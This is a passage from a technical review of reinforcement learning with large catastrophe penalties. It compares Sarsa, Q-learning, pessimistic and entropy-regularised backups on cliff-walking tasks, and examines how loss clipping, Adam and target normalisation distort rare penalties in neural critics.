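where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Over many visits, this amounts to averaging over the agent's exploring policy. With a fixed exploration rate, Sarsa therefore converges to the values of the ε-greedy policy instead of the optimal values, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains.

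For Q-learning, stepping down from a square on the edge is worth −100 plus the optimal value of the start, or −113. The maximum excludes that action, so the values of the squares along the edge reflect only the number of steps left to the goal, and Q-learning settles on the edge path. Sarsa's values include the occasional fall, so it settles on a longer path further up.

With ε = 0.1, Q-learning gets less reward per episode during training, even though it has learned the better path. On each of the ten edge squares, the agent has a 2.5% chance of taking a random step down, so roughly 22% of crossings end in a fall. The agent starts again after each fall, so it averages about 0.29 falls per completed episode and loses about 29 points. Taking the top row adds only 4 steps. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same two routes at ε = 0.3 and finds that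 more exploration lowers performance in its cliff world because the agent falls more often.

The ranking reverses if the agent stops exploring after training. Without random moves, the edge path gives −13 and the top row gives −17. Both methods converge to the edge path if the exploration rate falls gradually to zero while the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

Moving up one row adds 2 steps but avoids an expected penalty of about 10 × (ε/4) × 100 = 250ε, where ε is the exploration rate. The edge therefore becomes the better route for the exploring agent once ε falls somewhere below 1%. With a catastrophe penalty of −1000 instead of −100, ε would have to fall below about 0.1%. If a designer stops reducing exploration at 1% or 5%, the agent may keep taking the detour permanently.

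*Taming the Noise* reports that Expected Sarsa also quickly learns to avoid the cliff, and that the paper's own method, which softens the maximum, is even better at avoiding it, though for a different reason.

### Sampling the next action

Sarsa and Expected Sarsa estimate the same values, but a large penalty makes Sarsa's targets very noisy. The step from state 2 to state 1 in the corridor at ε = 0.1 is an example, assuming the estimates at state 1 are already correct. On 95% of visits, the agent then turns round, and the Sarsa target is about −2.7. On the other 5%, it steps off, and the target is −990. The average is the correct value, −52, but the standard deviation is about 215.

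With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for this step would keep fluctuating around −52 with a standard deviation of about 49. With a step size of 1, it would jump between −2.7 and −990. Expected Sarsa computes the average directly, so its target is −52 on every visit.

van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues (2009), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, prove that Expected Sarsa's updates have zero variance in deterministic environments, which allows a step size of 1. They also tested the three methods on cliff walking with an exploration rate of 0.1, measuring the average return over the first 100 episodes and over 100,000. Expected Sarsa did best at every step size they tried. Over 100 episodes, its best step size was indeed 1, while Sarsa needed a lower one.

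Q-learning also did best with a step size slightly below 1, which surprised them because its updates in this task aren't random either. They attribute this to Q-learning first finding a detour and then gradually moving toward the edge. A slightly smaller step size delays that move and the resulting falls.

Over 100,000 episodes, the step size made no difference to the average return of Q-learning or Expected Sarsa. Sarsa's average return came close to Expected Sarsa's only at a step size of 0.1. At high step sizes, Sarsa's estimates diverged, and its average return was lower than over the first 100 episodes. The deadly triad cannot be the cause, because it requires function approximation and these values were stored in a table.

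The way the task handles falls probably contributes to the divergence. Rewards are not discounted and episodes continue after a fall, so a policy that keeps wandering or falling can accumulate unlimited negative reward. Sarsa could not diverge this way in the corridor, because every target is either −1000 or 0.99 times an existing estimate. Estimates that start between −1000 and 0 therefore stay in that range at any step size up to 1, though they may still be very noisy.

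### Exploratory falls in multi-step returns

Multi-step returns carry a penalty back to earlier states faster, but they can undo the effect of the maximum. They take the maximum only after the last of the n steps, so the reward from any random move before then counts in full.

Suppose the agent walks from state 3 to state 2, then to state 1, and then steps off the edge at random. The one-step target for leaving state 3 is 0, which is the optimal value. The three-step target is 0.99² × (−1000) ≈ −980, because it includes the penalty for the last step even though the agent could have avoided that step after leaving state 3.

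Two-step returns are enough to make a learner that nominally takes the maximum behave almost like an on-policy learner. After the agent moves from state 2 to state 1, the next reward is −1000 with probability 5%. The average two-step target is therefore 0.05 × 0.99 × (−1000) = −49.5, compared with 0 for one-step Q-learning and −52 for an expectation backup.

A replay buffer can make this worse, because it also holds transitions from earlier in training, when the agent explored more. If the agent chose actions at random when it collected the data, the average target for the same step is −495. So the estimate may reflect mistakes that the current policy would rarely make.

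The standard remedy is to stop following the return at the first action that the greedy policy would not have taken. Watkins's Q(λ), the original version of Q-learning with eligibility traces, sets the traces to zero at that point. In the example, the learner stops at state 1, before the random step, and uses the maximum action value there, which is 0. The step off the edge still gets a target of −1000, because the cutoff applies only to actions after the one being updated.

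A more general correction uses the ratio

ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

where π is the target policy, whose values the learner wants, and μ is the behaviour policy that produced the data. If π is greedy and μ is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, ρ is 0 for a step off the edge and 1/0.95 for turning round at state 1. Multiplying the rest of the return by ρ removes the exploratory fall, but it also removes everything else that would have followed. The slightly larger weights on the other returns make up for this on average, at the price of noisier targets. De Asis and Sutton (2018), in *Per-decision Multi-step Temporal Difference Learning with Control Variates*, add a correction term so that when ρ is 0, the learner bootstraps from its current estimates instead of cutting the return. For a greedy target policy, this again means taking the maximum.

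Both remedies reduce the number of steps that each update can use. At state 1 of the corridor, a greedy agent with ε = 0.1 departs from its preferred action once in 20 visits. If the same were true at every state, a trace would last about 20 steps on average. Under a random policy with two actions, it would last about 2. Updates are therefore nearly one-step early in training, when faster propagation would help most.

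Cutting the return at a random move also discards some valid evidence. In a dead end, every action leads to the catastrophe, so the random move did not cause the penalty that follows it. The learner still cuts the return, and the penalty has to propagate back through ordinary backups.

### Which random moves should count

Q-learning is Expected Sarsa with a greedy target policy, as De Asis and Sutton point out, so the two methods are more alike than their behaviour at the cliff suggests. In practice, choosing between them means choosing which policy the values should describe. The natural choice is the policy the agent will follow when its falls matter.

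The maximum backup is right for an agent that trains in a simulator and then acts greedily, because it estimates the value of the greedy policy. Falls in the simulator only use computing time, and an expected backup would lower the agent's value estimates to account for random moves it no longer makes once trained. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* notes that researchers often train Q-learning agents with exploration and evaluate them without it. Q-learning's poor score in cliff walking includes exploratory moves, so it does not count against Q-learning under that kind of evaluation.

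An expected backup is right for a robot that learns on a real ledge, because each exploratory fall does damage. It is also right for an agent that keeps exploring after training, a practice *Taming the Noise* describes as common. With a max backup, such an agent would walk along the edge as if it never made a random move.

The average can use a different exploration rate from the one the agent uses during training. If the agent explores at 10% during training but only 1% afterwards, the designer can compute the average with ε = 0.01. State 1 of the corridor then has a value of −5.0 instead of −52.6. This value is correct for the later policy but understates the danger during training.

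A low exploration rate does not work for every task. The cliff experiment in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* used a maze with a narrow passage between its two sides. An exploration rate of 0.1 performed badly there, so the experimenters raised it. The more exploration a task needs, the more the values learned with maximum backups will differ from those learned with expected backups.

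Neither rule accounts for disturbances missing from the training data. If the real floor is icy and the simulated one is dry, Q-learning will give state 1 a value of 0 instead of the correct −52.6. Expected Sarsa with ε = 0.1 would get this number right only because the exploration rate happens to match the ice. Gusts of wind that always push toward the edge, or a slip rate of 20%, would require a different margin. It is safer to simulate the disturbance, so that a max backup accounts for it, than to rely on exploration noise as a substitute.

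The maximum and expected backups agree if the agent never explores over the edge. Fatemi and colleagues cap the probability of each action at 1 + Q*(s, a), with values scaled from −1 to 0. In the dry corridor, this rules out "toward" at state 1 and leaves every other action unrestricted. An expected backup under the restricted policy then gives every state a value of 0, the same as the maximum backup. But the cap depends on accurate values. If all estimates start at zero, it restricts nothing at state 1 until the agent has fallen or someone supplies data from earlier falls.

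## Pessimistic and entropy-regularised backups

A max backup ignores the agent's own mistakes, while an expectation backup weights them by how often the chosen policy makes them. Other rules are designed to spread a penalty by giving extra weight to bad outcomes or bad actions. Entropy-regularised learning, which rewards an agent for acting unpredictably, also spreads the penalty, but as a side effect and by an amount that often hardly depends on the penalty's size.

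### When one slip is enough

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a treacherous guide and proposed to judge a policy by its worst possible outcome. His algorithm is a worst-case counterpart to Q-learning. He stated it in terms of costs; García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it with rewards:

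Q(s, a) ← min( Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

This update has no step size. It lowers an estimate to its target whenever the target is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the estimate has to start at or above the true value. One fall therefore lowers the estimate for stepping off to −1000, and no later experience can raise it. Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 would lower it to −100.

The update still takes the maximum over the agent's own actions, so on a dry floor the finished table is the same as under Q-learning. On ice, the agent eventually slips over the edge while trying to walk away from state 1, and that one slip sets the value of "away" to −1000, the same as the other action there. A slip from state 2 then gives −990, and the level corridor ends up with the values of the slope, where the agent cannot turn round. A lower chance of slipping, even one in a million steps,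 delays these values but does not change them.

State 10 ends up with a value of −914, although an agent that walks away from there on 5% ice has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling. One slip at each distance, in order from the edge outward, is enough because the backups join them together, so the learner never has to see ten slips in a row.

An example of Heger's, which García and Fernández reproduce, is more favourable to the worst-case criterion. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but may return only 44 + 2γ, while another returns 310 + 2γ every time. The criterion picks the second policy, which lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the minimum by 266.

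Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 on a cliff world with random transitions. García and Fernández report that he found it extremely pessimistic, which could do more harm than good. Heger had already proposed a milder criterion that ignores very bad returns if their probability under the policy is below a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1%, an agent walking away on the ice would still count a fall from state 2 (0.28%) but not one from state 3 (0.015%).

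García and Fernández also describe a rule that gives negative TD errors more weight than positive ones. If they get three times the weight, the long-run effect on the ice is the same as raising the chance of a slip from 5% to 13.6%, and the value of state 1 drops from −52.6 to −157. On a dry floor, the weighting doesn't change the final values, because every TD error shrinks to zero.

### Mixing the best action with the worst

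Gaskett's own proposal, β-pessimistic Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the target with a mixture:

V(s) = (1 − β) max Q(s, a) + β min Q(s, a)

The number β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 gives Q-learning. In the corridor, the best action is always "away" and the worst is always "toward", so the rule gives "toward" a weight of β at every distance. From state 2 onward the values then obey

V(d) = γ [β V(d−1) + (1 − β) V(d+1)]

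which is the recurrence for an exploring agent with β in place of q, the chance of moving toward the cliff. An agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 moves toward the cliff 5% of the time. So β = 0.05 gives exactly the values of that agent's policy, −52.6, −2.7 and −0.14, even if the agent never makes a random move. Likewise, β = 0.5 gives the values of the random policy.

The next table compares these rules on a dry floor and on a floor where the agent slips on 5% of steps.

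| Rule | Dry, state 1 | Dry, state 3 | Icy, state 1 | Icy, state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max backup | 0 | 0 | −52.6 | −0.14 |
| β = 0.05 | −52.6 | −0.14 | −105 | −1.1 |
| β = 0.5 | −876 | −660 | −876 | −660 |
| β = 1 | −1000 | −980 | −999 | −977 |
| Heger's rule | 0 | 0 | −1000 | −980 |

At β = 1, Gaskett's rule is very different from Heger's on the dry floor, although García and Fernández describe it as the minimax algorithm. Gaskett's rule takes the minimum over the agent's own actions, so its values at β = 1 describe an agent that always walks toward the cliff. Heger's takes the minimum over the outcomes of chance and leaves the agent free to choose its best action.

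β and the exploration rate correspond less closely when there are more than two actions. An exploring agent divides its random moves evenly among all the actions, so with 100 actions, one of them fatal, an exploration rate of 0.1 gives the fatal action a 0.1% chance. The β rule puts all of β on the worst action regardless of how many actions there are, so β = 0.05 still gives the fatal action a weight of 5%.

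This helps in a dead end that the learner has only partly explored. The previous section described one with four fatal actions, where the maximum stayed at 0 until the learner had tried all four. With β = 0.5, the state's value falls to −500 as soon as the learner has fully learned the value of the first action. The drawback is that a safe state with one fatal action among many loses just as much value.

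García and Fernández report that in Gaskett's cliff world, β = 0.5 was as pessimistic as Heger's rule, although the agent sometimes reached the goal, which it did not under Heger's rule. The corridor suggests that a value as moderate as 0.5 is already extreme because the agent's value estimates then assume it will choose its worst action on half of all future steps.

### Preparing for a faulty controller

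Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, supply a more concrete meaning for the mixing weight. They assume that at each step something other than the agent, such as an attacker or a fault, may take control. Their κ-operator averages the next state's action values over all possible controllers:

V(s) = Σᵢ pᵢ(s) Σₐ σᵢ(a|s) Q(s, a)

Here pᵢ(s) is the probability that controller i is in charge, and σᵢ(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a. A random fault is a controller that picks every action equally often. If the only other controller is an attacker that is in charge with probability κ and always picks the worst action, the formula becomes Gaskett's with κ in place of β. Klima and colleagues call this version Q(κ). Expected Sarsa(κ) replaces the maximum with the average over the agent's exploring policy.

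In the corridor with κ = 0.1, the setting in most of the paper's experiments, state 1 is worth −111 under Q(κ). Under Expected Sarsa(κ) with an exploration rate of 0.1, it is worth −169 because this value accounts for the agent's own random moves as well as the attacks.

The operator lets a learner prepare for attacks that never happen in training. But the learner works out the attacker's choice from its own table, so the table's estimates must already reflect which actions are fatal. As long as the estimate for stepping off is 0, the minimum is 0 too, and κ has no effect.

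Klima and colleagues prove that, if κ stays fixed, both methods converge to the values that are optimal for that level of attack. The proof assumes a table with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and suitably shrinking step sizes. It relies on the fact that if two tables differ by at most x in every entry, the weighted averages of maximum and minimum used in their backups also differ by at most x, and discounting then shrinks the difference at every step. Pessimism of this kind therefore does not make a tabular learner unstable. For Expected Sarsa(κ), the proof also needs a fixed exploration rate, and convergence under a falling rate remains an open question.

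If κ falls to zero during training, both methods converge to the ordinary optimal values Q*, provided that Expected Sarsa(κ) also becomes greedy while still trying every action infinitely often. For Q(κ), the proof bounds the distortion that pessimism adds to each target by

γκ × (largest gap between the best and worst action in any state)

A catastrophe penalty makes that gap large. In the corridor the gap is about 1000, so κ has to drop to about 0.001 before the bound falls below 1. With ordinary rewards and a gap of 1, the bound would be below 1 from the start.

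Klima and colleagues tested the methods on the cliff-walking task and a "puddle world" in which two learners steer the same robot, one vertically and the other horizontally. A puddle carried the same penalty as the cliff and also sent the robot back to the start. They used an exploration rate of 0.1 and compared the methods with no disturbance, with random actions on 10% of steps, and with the worst action on 10% of steps.

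Averaged over 300 trials, the κ methods beat Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa in the first 100 episodes, most clearly under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they still beat Q-learning and Sarsa but did only at least as well as Expected Sarsa. These runs used no discounting, although the argument for a fixed κ relies on it.

In a further test, Klima and colleagues trained every method for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then attacked the learned policies for 50,000 episodes. The attack probability ranged from 0.001 to 0.2 per state, with κ set to match. In cliff walking, the κ methods sometimes did no better than Sarsa or Expected Sarsa, which Klima and colleagues attribute to the small number of safe routes. In the puddle world, Q(κ) did best over the whole range. When κ was fixed at 0.1 and the true attack probability differed from it, the κ methods still beat the others in most cases.

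Even with κ = 0.001, Q(κ) chose a route as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. The corridor shows how such a small weight can matter. At this κ, state 1 is worth −1.0 and state 3 almost 0. The difference breaks the tie that a max backup leaves between the two actions at state 2, in favour of walking away, but it is too small to outweigh a reward of 10 at state 1.

### Anxiety as pessimism about later choices

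Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, review a model by Zorowitz and colleagues that applies Gaskett's rule to human anxiety. The model starts from the fact that, when a backup takes the maximum over actions, the ability to avoid a danger later should stop the threat from spreading to earlier situations, leaving little reason to avoid them. For example, cars endanger pedestrians, but someone who follows the traffic signals gains little extra safety by staying indoors.

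In the model, the weight on the worst action represents an anxious person's doubt that they will make the right choice later. Zorowitz and colleagues computed values for a gridworld with one rewarding square (+10), one harmful square (−10) and a discount factor of 0.95. With no pessimism, the harmful square did not lower the value of its surroundings. As the weight rose, negative value spread across the grid, and the simulated agent kept further from the harmful square. Zorowitz and colleagues compare this pattern with three symptoms of anxiety: exaggerated estimates of threat, fear that generalises to neutral situations, and persistent avoidance.

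The model also reproduces a laboratory result. In a task where people earn money for each pump of a virtual balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts, more anxious people tend to stop earlier. More pessimistic simulated agents also stop earlier.

Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that the slow spread of values may help explain why anxiety often returns after treatment. Suppose a learner has settled on the corridor values for β = 0.5 and then drops its mistaken belief, switching to β = 0. Each full pass over the states removes only about 14% of what is left of the old values, so the value of state 1 still needs about 45 passes to get within 1 point of zero.

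These results all come from simulations. They show that one assumption can produce several patterns that look like anxiety, but not that anxious people compute values this way. People usually prefer an option that leads to a further choice, even when the choice cannot improve the outcome. One new prediction of the model is that this preference should be weaker or reversed in anxious people, which Zorowitz and colleagues left for future experiments to test.

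Avoidance alone would also not show what a person is pessimistic about. A dry corridor with β = 0.05 and an icy corridor with a max backup have the same state values, so doubts about one's own actions and doubts about the world can produce the same avoidance. Mahajan and Seymour list as a further limitation that someone has to specify how pessimistic the learner should be about its future control. This limitation applies to engineers as well.

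### The soft maximum

Entropy-regularised learning adds a bonus to the reward at every step, equal to a temperature T times the entropy of the policy. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice of action is. It is 0 if the agent is certain to take one action and log n if it picks among n actions equally often (with natural logarithms). The best policy for this combined objective chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), and the backup becomes a soft maximum:

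V(s) = T log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/T)

At T = 1, a state with two safe actions, both worth 0, has a value of log 2 (about 0.69), which is the entropy bonus for choosing between them at random. If one action is instead fatal, with a value of −1000, the sum of exponentials falls from 2 to 1 + exp(−1000), which is effectively 1, and the state's value drops by log 2 to effectively 0. A fatal action worth −100 would cause the same drop to more than 40 decimal places.

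In general, the loss can never exceed T log 2 in a state with two actions. The table gives it for three temperatures.

| Temperature | Loss, penalty 100 | Loss, penalty 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 38 | 69 |
| 1000 | 49 | 380 |

When a state still has a safe action, the penalty's size matters only if the temperature is of a similar order. Otherwise, the state's value falls only because it has one fewer usable action. If one of four actions is fatal, the value falls by T log(4/3), or 0.29 at T = 1. With 100 actions, it falls by only 0.01. In a dead end, the soft maximum passes on the whole penalty, apart from the small entropy bonus, because every action is fatal.

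In the corridor at T = 1, a state far from the cliff has a value of 69.3, all of it from future bonuses. The value is about 68.0 at state 3, 67.7 at state 2 and 67.0 at state 1. The cliff therefore lowers the value of state 1 by about 2.3, compared with 876 under the random policy. A one-off reward of 10 for stepping from state 2 to state 1 would outweigh that reduction, whether the penalty was −1000 or −1,000,000.

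### Sampled actions in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used entropy-regularised algorithm, usually controls continuous quantities such as motor torques, so it cannot sum over every action. It trains a second network to represent the policy, draws one next action a′ from it, and uses the target

y = r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − T log π(a′|s′)]

If the policy had exactly the probabilities of the soft maximum, every sampled action would give the same target. At T = 1, a fatal action with Q = −1000 would have a log-probability of about −1000, which the target subtracts from Q, so the two would cancel.

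A learned policy is only an approximation, so the cancellation fails. Suppose there are two actions and the policy gives the fatal one a probability of 1%. When SAC samples that action, the bracket is −1000 + 4.6, or about −995. The other 99% of samples give about 0.01. The average is −9.9 instead of 0, and the standard deviation is about 99. Unlike the exact soft maximum, this average grows in proportion to the penalty.

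The usual Gaussian policy makes it hard to avoid leaving some probability on fatal actions, because it has tails on both sides and cannot stop sharply at the edge of the safe range. To cut the chance of a fatal action from 1% to 0.01%, the mean has to move from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations away from the edge, or the distribution has to narrow. SAC also commonly takes the lower of two critics' estimates, which adds a different kind of pessimism.

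### Why a higher temperature needs a larger penalty

The soft maximum always gives the fatal action some probability. In a state with one safe action worth 0 and one fatal action worth −C, that probability is 1 / (1 + exp(C/T)). At T = 1, a penalty of 14 brings it below one in a million. At T = 100, that takes a penalty of 1,400, and a penalty of 1,000 leaves the probability at about 1 in 22,000.

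In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) analyse this interaction for finite, deterministic environments. They call a policy δ-safe if, wherever the agent can still stay safe, each action that would end that possibility has a probability of at most δ. They prove that, for any temperature and any δ above zero, every penalty above some finite size makes the optimal policy δ-safe. A large enough penalty also brings the optimal policy arbitrarily close to the best policy that never takes such an action. No finite penalty makes the two policies identical, although a large enough one would without the entropy bonus.

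People often run a trained policy by always taking its most probable action. Massiani and colleagues prove that an agent run this way is completely safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold.

Another theorem shows that, as the temperature T grows, the values of the problem with only safe actions, divided by T, approach those of an agent that maximises entropy alone. When the soft backup is divided by T, the scaled rewards and penalties shrink as T grows, while the scaled entropy bonus stays the same size. For the same reason, any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small when unsafe actions are available.

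The cliff experiment uses a small gridworld with a discount factor of 0.95, three cliff squares in the middle of the bottom row and a target column on the right. Each step outside the cliff and the target gives a reward of −1. In one version, a fence removes the fatal actions, so the agent has three actions instead of four in squares beside the cliff. As the temperature rises, the most likely route moves away from these squares and takes longer to reach the target. When entropy is the only goal, an agent that starts on the left moves towards the top left corner instead of the target.

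Without the fence, an agent that enters the cliff receives a one-off penalty and stays there for good. The episode continues, so the agent keeps collecting the full entropy bonus, which is worth T log 4 / (1 − 0.95), or about 27.7T. At T = 4 that is 111 points, as much as the target would offer. Massiani and colleagues found that the smallest penalty that keeps the most probable action safe rises with the temperature.

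Ending the episode changes this calculation, because the agent then forfeits all later bonuses. Massiani and colleagues note that termination acts as an additional penalty that grows with the temperature. In the corridor, it would be enough by itself to deter the agent. With a penalty of 0 and T = 1, stepping off would forfeit about 67 points of future bonus, so the agent would step off with a probability of about exp(−67).

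Massiani and colleagues used termination in their tests with SAC. In one test, a pendulum received a penalty of 90 for tilting 90° or more, while the ordinary reward drew it toward a lean of 40° that it could not hold. The agents trained without disturbances. They were then tested using each policy's most probable action, with random torque of up to half the motor's maximum added. Agents trained at a temperature of T = 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, compared with 96% at T = 0.2 and 100% at T = 0.5. The penalty was the same throughout, so the extra safety margin came from the higher temperature. Agents trained at higher temperatures earned somewhat less reward because they stood more upright. The evidence for this robustness to noise is experimental, and the theorems do not guarantee it.

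The smallest sufficient penalty also depends on the length of dead ends. If the penalty arrives only at the catastrophe, it has to grow exponentially with the length of the longest dead end, as in the bound that Thomas and colleagues derived without entropy. Penalising the agent earlier can reduce the penalty needed. Massiani and colleagues warn that too high a penalty may cause numerical instability when a neural network has to learn the values, although theory alone would favour the largest possible penalty.

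## What very large targets do to the training of the network

A neural network learns a penalty by changing weights shared across states, and the size of each change depends on the size of the TD error. A very large penalty can therefore disrupt training. The usual protections prevent this, but several also make a rare catastrophe look harmless.

### One penalty in a batch of 32

Networks learn by gradient descent, which moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces a loss. The standard loss for a critic is half the squared TD error:

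L = ½δ², with gradient −δ ∇Q(s, a)

where ∇Q(s, a) lists how strongly the estimate responds to each weight. Compared with an error of 1, an error of −1000 gives a loss a million times as large and, if the estimates respond equally strongly, a gradient a thousand times as large.

Suppose a batch of 32 transitions contains one new fall, with an error of −1000, and 31 ordinary transitions with errors of size 1. The learner averages the 32 gradients. The fall contributes 1000/32, or about 31, and the others together contribute at most 1, even if their gradients all point in the same direction. The fall accounts for at least 97% of the update and 99.997% of the loss. A step size that suits the ordinary errors is far too large for this batch, but reducing it to suit the fall makes ordinary learning very slow.

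The problem can be worse in the lower layers, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. The gradient there is the TD error multiplied by the weights of the last layer, and those weights also grow with the values the network must produce. Doubling the targets therefore quadruples the updates to the lower layers.

A further complication is that the TD error does not say how far an estimate will actually move. In a table, the estimate moves by αδ. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, compare the usual TD error with the change in the prediction after the update, divided by the step size. For a linear critic, which computes Q as a weighted sum of features x, they show that

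(change in estimate) / α = δ × ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. With a step size of 0.1 and ‖x‖² = 5, the first fall lowers the estimate from 0 to −500 instead of −100. With ‖x‖² = 30, it overshoots to −3000, the next fall sends it to +3000, and the error doubles each time. The size of the penalty does not decide whether a linear critic overshoots, because it does not appear in α‖x‖², but it does set the size of the overshoot.

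No such simple formula holds for a nonlinear network. Rojas and Lee found that, on the Atari game Breakout, the gap between the two errors was larger in a larger network and shrank as learning settled. They did not test large penalties. The clearest harm they found was in algorithms that also use the TD error to estimate the average reward per step. In these algorithms, the usual version of the error could make that estimate diverge.

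### Gradient clipping and Adam

Gradient clipping limits the length of the batch gradient. If ∇Q has length 1 for every transition, the batch with the fall has a gradient of about 31, and a cap of 10 shrinks it to about a third. Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, so the fall still dominates the update, and the 31 ordinary transitions lose about two thirds of their effect.

The cap can also change the value that the critic learns. Take a risky action that gives +1 in 99% of cases and −1000 in 1%, and ends the episode either way. Its true value is

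0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −9.01

Suppose the critic represents this action's value as a single number, and each batch contains 32 samples of the action. About 27.5% of batches then include a catastrophe, and the cap shrinks the gradients of only those batches. With a cap of 10, the estimate settles at about −2.8. With a cap of 1, it settles at +0.6, so the action looks better than doing nothing.

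Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each weight's step by dividing a running average of the weight's gradients by their running root mean square. Late in training, when ordinary errors may be around 0.03, a new penalty of −1000 raises the batch gradient about a thousandfold. Plain gradient descent would move the weight about a thousand times as far as usual. With Adam's common settings (0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages), the weight moves by at most about 3.2 times the learning rate in that update, and by about 32 times in total as momentum continues to move it in later updates.

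Adam's running average of squared gradients stays high after the spike, which makes ordinary updates to that weight about 30 times smaller. It takes roughly 5,800 more updates for them to recover to half their normal size. A single surprising fall can therefore slow learning about safe states long after the batch that contained it.

### How the Huber loss hides a rare catastrophe

The Huber loss limits the influence of each transition separately. With a threshold of 1, it is

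L(δ) = ½δ² if |δ| ≤ 1, and |δ| − ½ otherwise

With a threshold of 1, the Huber loss has a gradient with respect to the TD error that never exceeds 1 in size, so an error of 1000 produces no larger a gradient than an error of 1. Clipping the TD error to the range from −1 to 1, as DQN did, has the same effect.

For the risky action, the estimate q settles where the two pulls balance:

0.99 × (1 − q) = 0.01 × 1

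This gives q ≈ 0.99, but the true value is −9.01. The size of the penalty does not appear in the equation, so penalties of −10 and −1,000,000 lead to the same estimate. An agent that can choose between this action and a guaranteed reward of 0.5 chooses the risky action.

With a small threshold, the Huber loss estimates something close to the median outcome, so the estimate stays positive until the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% and then drops abruptly to about −999. The estimate for the risky action is 1 − δ/99, where δ is the threshold, so it falls below zero only once δ exceeds 99. Recovering the true mean takes a threshold of about 991, which gives hardly any protection against large gradients.

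When the outcome is certain, the estimate still reaches the correct value under the Huber loss, only more slowly. In the dry corridor, with a table and a step size of 0.1, each fall lowers the estimate for stepping off by at most 0.1, so the learner needs about 10,000 falls to reach −1000. With the squared error, the estimate reaches −271 after three falls. On the icy floor, where the agent slips on 5% of steps, the Huber loss permanently distorts the values. State 1 ends up at about −0.06 instead of −52.6, which removes almost all of the agent's reason to stay away from the edge.

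Applying the Huber function to each sampled TD error reduces the weight of the rare penalty. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) instead applies it to the average TD error of a state. For the risky action, that average is zero at q = −9.01, so the penalty keeps its full weight. The function then only limits how far one state with a persistent error can distort a critic that cannot fit every state. This method requires a second learned function to estimate the average error, because a single sample gives a biased gradient.

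One of their test problems resembles the risky action. The start state has a 1% chance of ending the episode with a reward of −1000 and otherwise leads into a random walk over 49 states, and the critic has only five features. The best solution under their loss was slightly more accurate than the best under the squared error. On a two-state problem where both states had the same features, the squared error's solution was about twenty times worse. On ordinary random walks, the squared error did slightly better.

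Patterson and colleagues argue that an agent in a cliff world only needs to learn that stepping off is worse than walking on, so fitting the exact penalty wastes the critic's capacity. This is right when the fall is certain. When it happens by chance, the size of the penalty can determine which action is better. With a penalty of −50 instead of −1000, the risky action would have a value of +0.49 and might well be worth taking.

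### Reward clipping and fixed ranges

Reward clipping, which turns −1000 into −1 before the learner receives it, gives the risky action a value of 0.98. It also distorts outcomes that are certain. Without discounting, a path that collects three rewards of 1 and then goes over the cliff is worth −997, but after clipping it is worth +2.

Clipping does no harm in Pong, where no reward is larger than 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth up to 1600 points, and that clipping makes it count the same as a pellet. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

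Categorical critics also limit targets, though less obviously. Such a critic outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of values between v_min and v_max, and its estimate is the probability-weighted average of those values. It treats any target below v_min as v_min. With a range from −10 to 10, the catastrophe's target becomes −10 and the estimate for the risky action is 0.89. On the slope, where every step leads toward the edge, the limit also makes the discounted penalty drop below 1 after 230 steps instead of 688.

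For each method, the table shows the estimate for the risky action and the highest chance of catastrophe at which the action still looks at least as good as an alternative worth 0.

| Method | Estimate at 1% risk | Highest accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −9.01 | 0.1% |
| Categorical critic, range −10 to 10 | 0.89 | 9.1% |
| Reward clipping to ±1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | 0.99 | 50% |

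Widening the range of a categorical critic makes it coarser. If 51 values cover the range from −1000 to 10, they are 20.2 apart, and a difference of 1 in the target shifts only 5% of the probability from one value to the next. Adding more values makes the spacing finer but doesn't reduce the effect of small errors in the probabilities. An extra 0.1% of probability on −1000 still lowers the estimate by about 1.

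### Normalising the targets

Another approach keeps the penalty and rescales the targets. The best-known version is Pop-Art, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced to replace reward clipping. The network learns the normalised target (y − μ)/σ, and the algorithm tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ with a step size β:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βy

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βy²

σ² = ν − μ²

Changing μ and σ would by itself change the estimate of every state. Suppose the targets so far have had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first −1000 arrives with β = 0.0001. The new mean is −0.1 and the new standard deviation about 10, so a safe state with an estimate of 5 would jump to about 50. To prevent this, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer's weights w and bias b in the opposite direction:

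w_new = (σ/σ_new) w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

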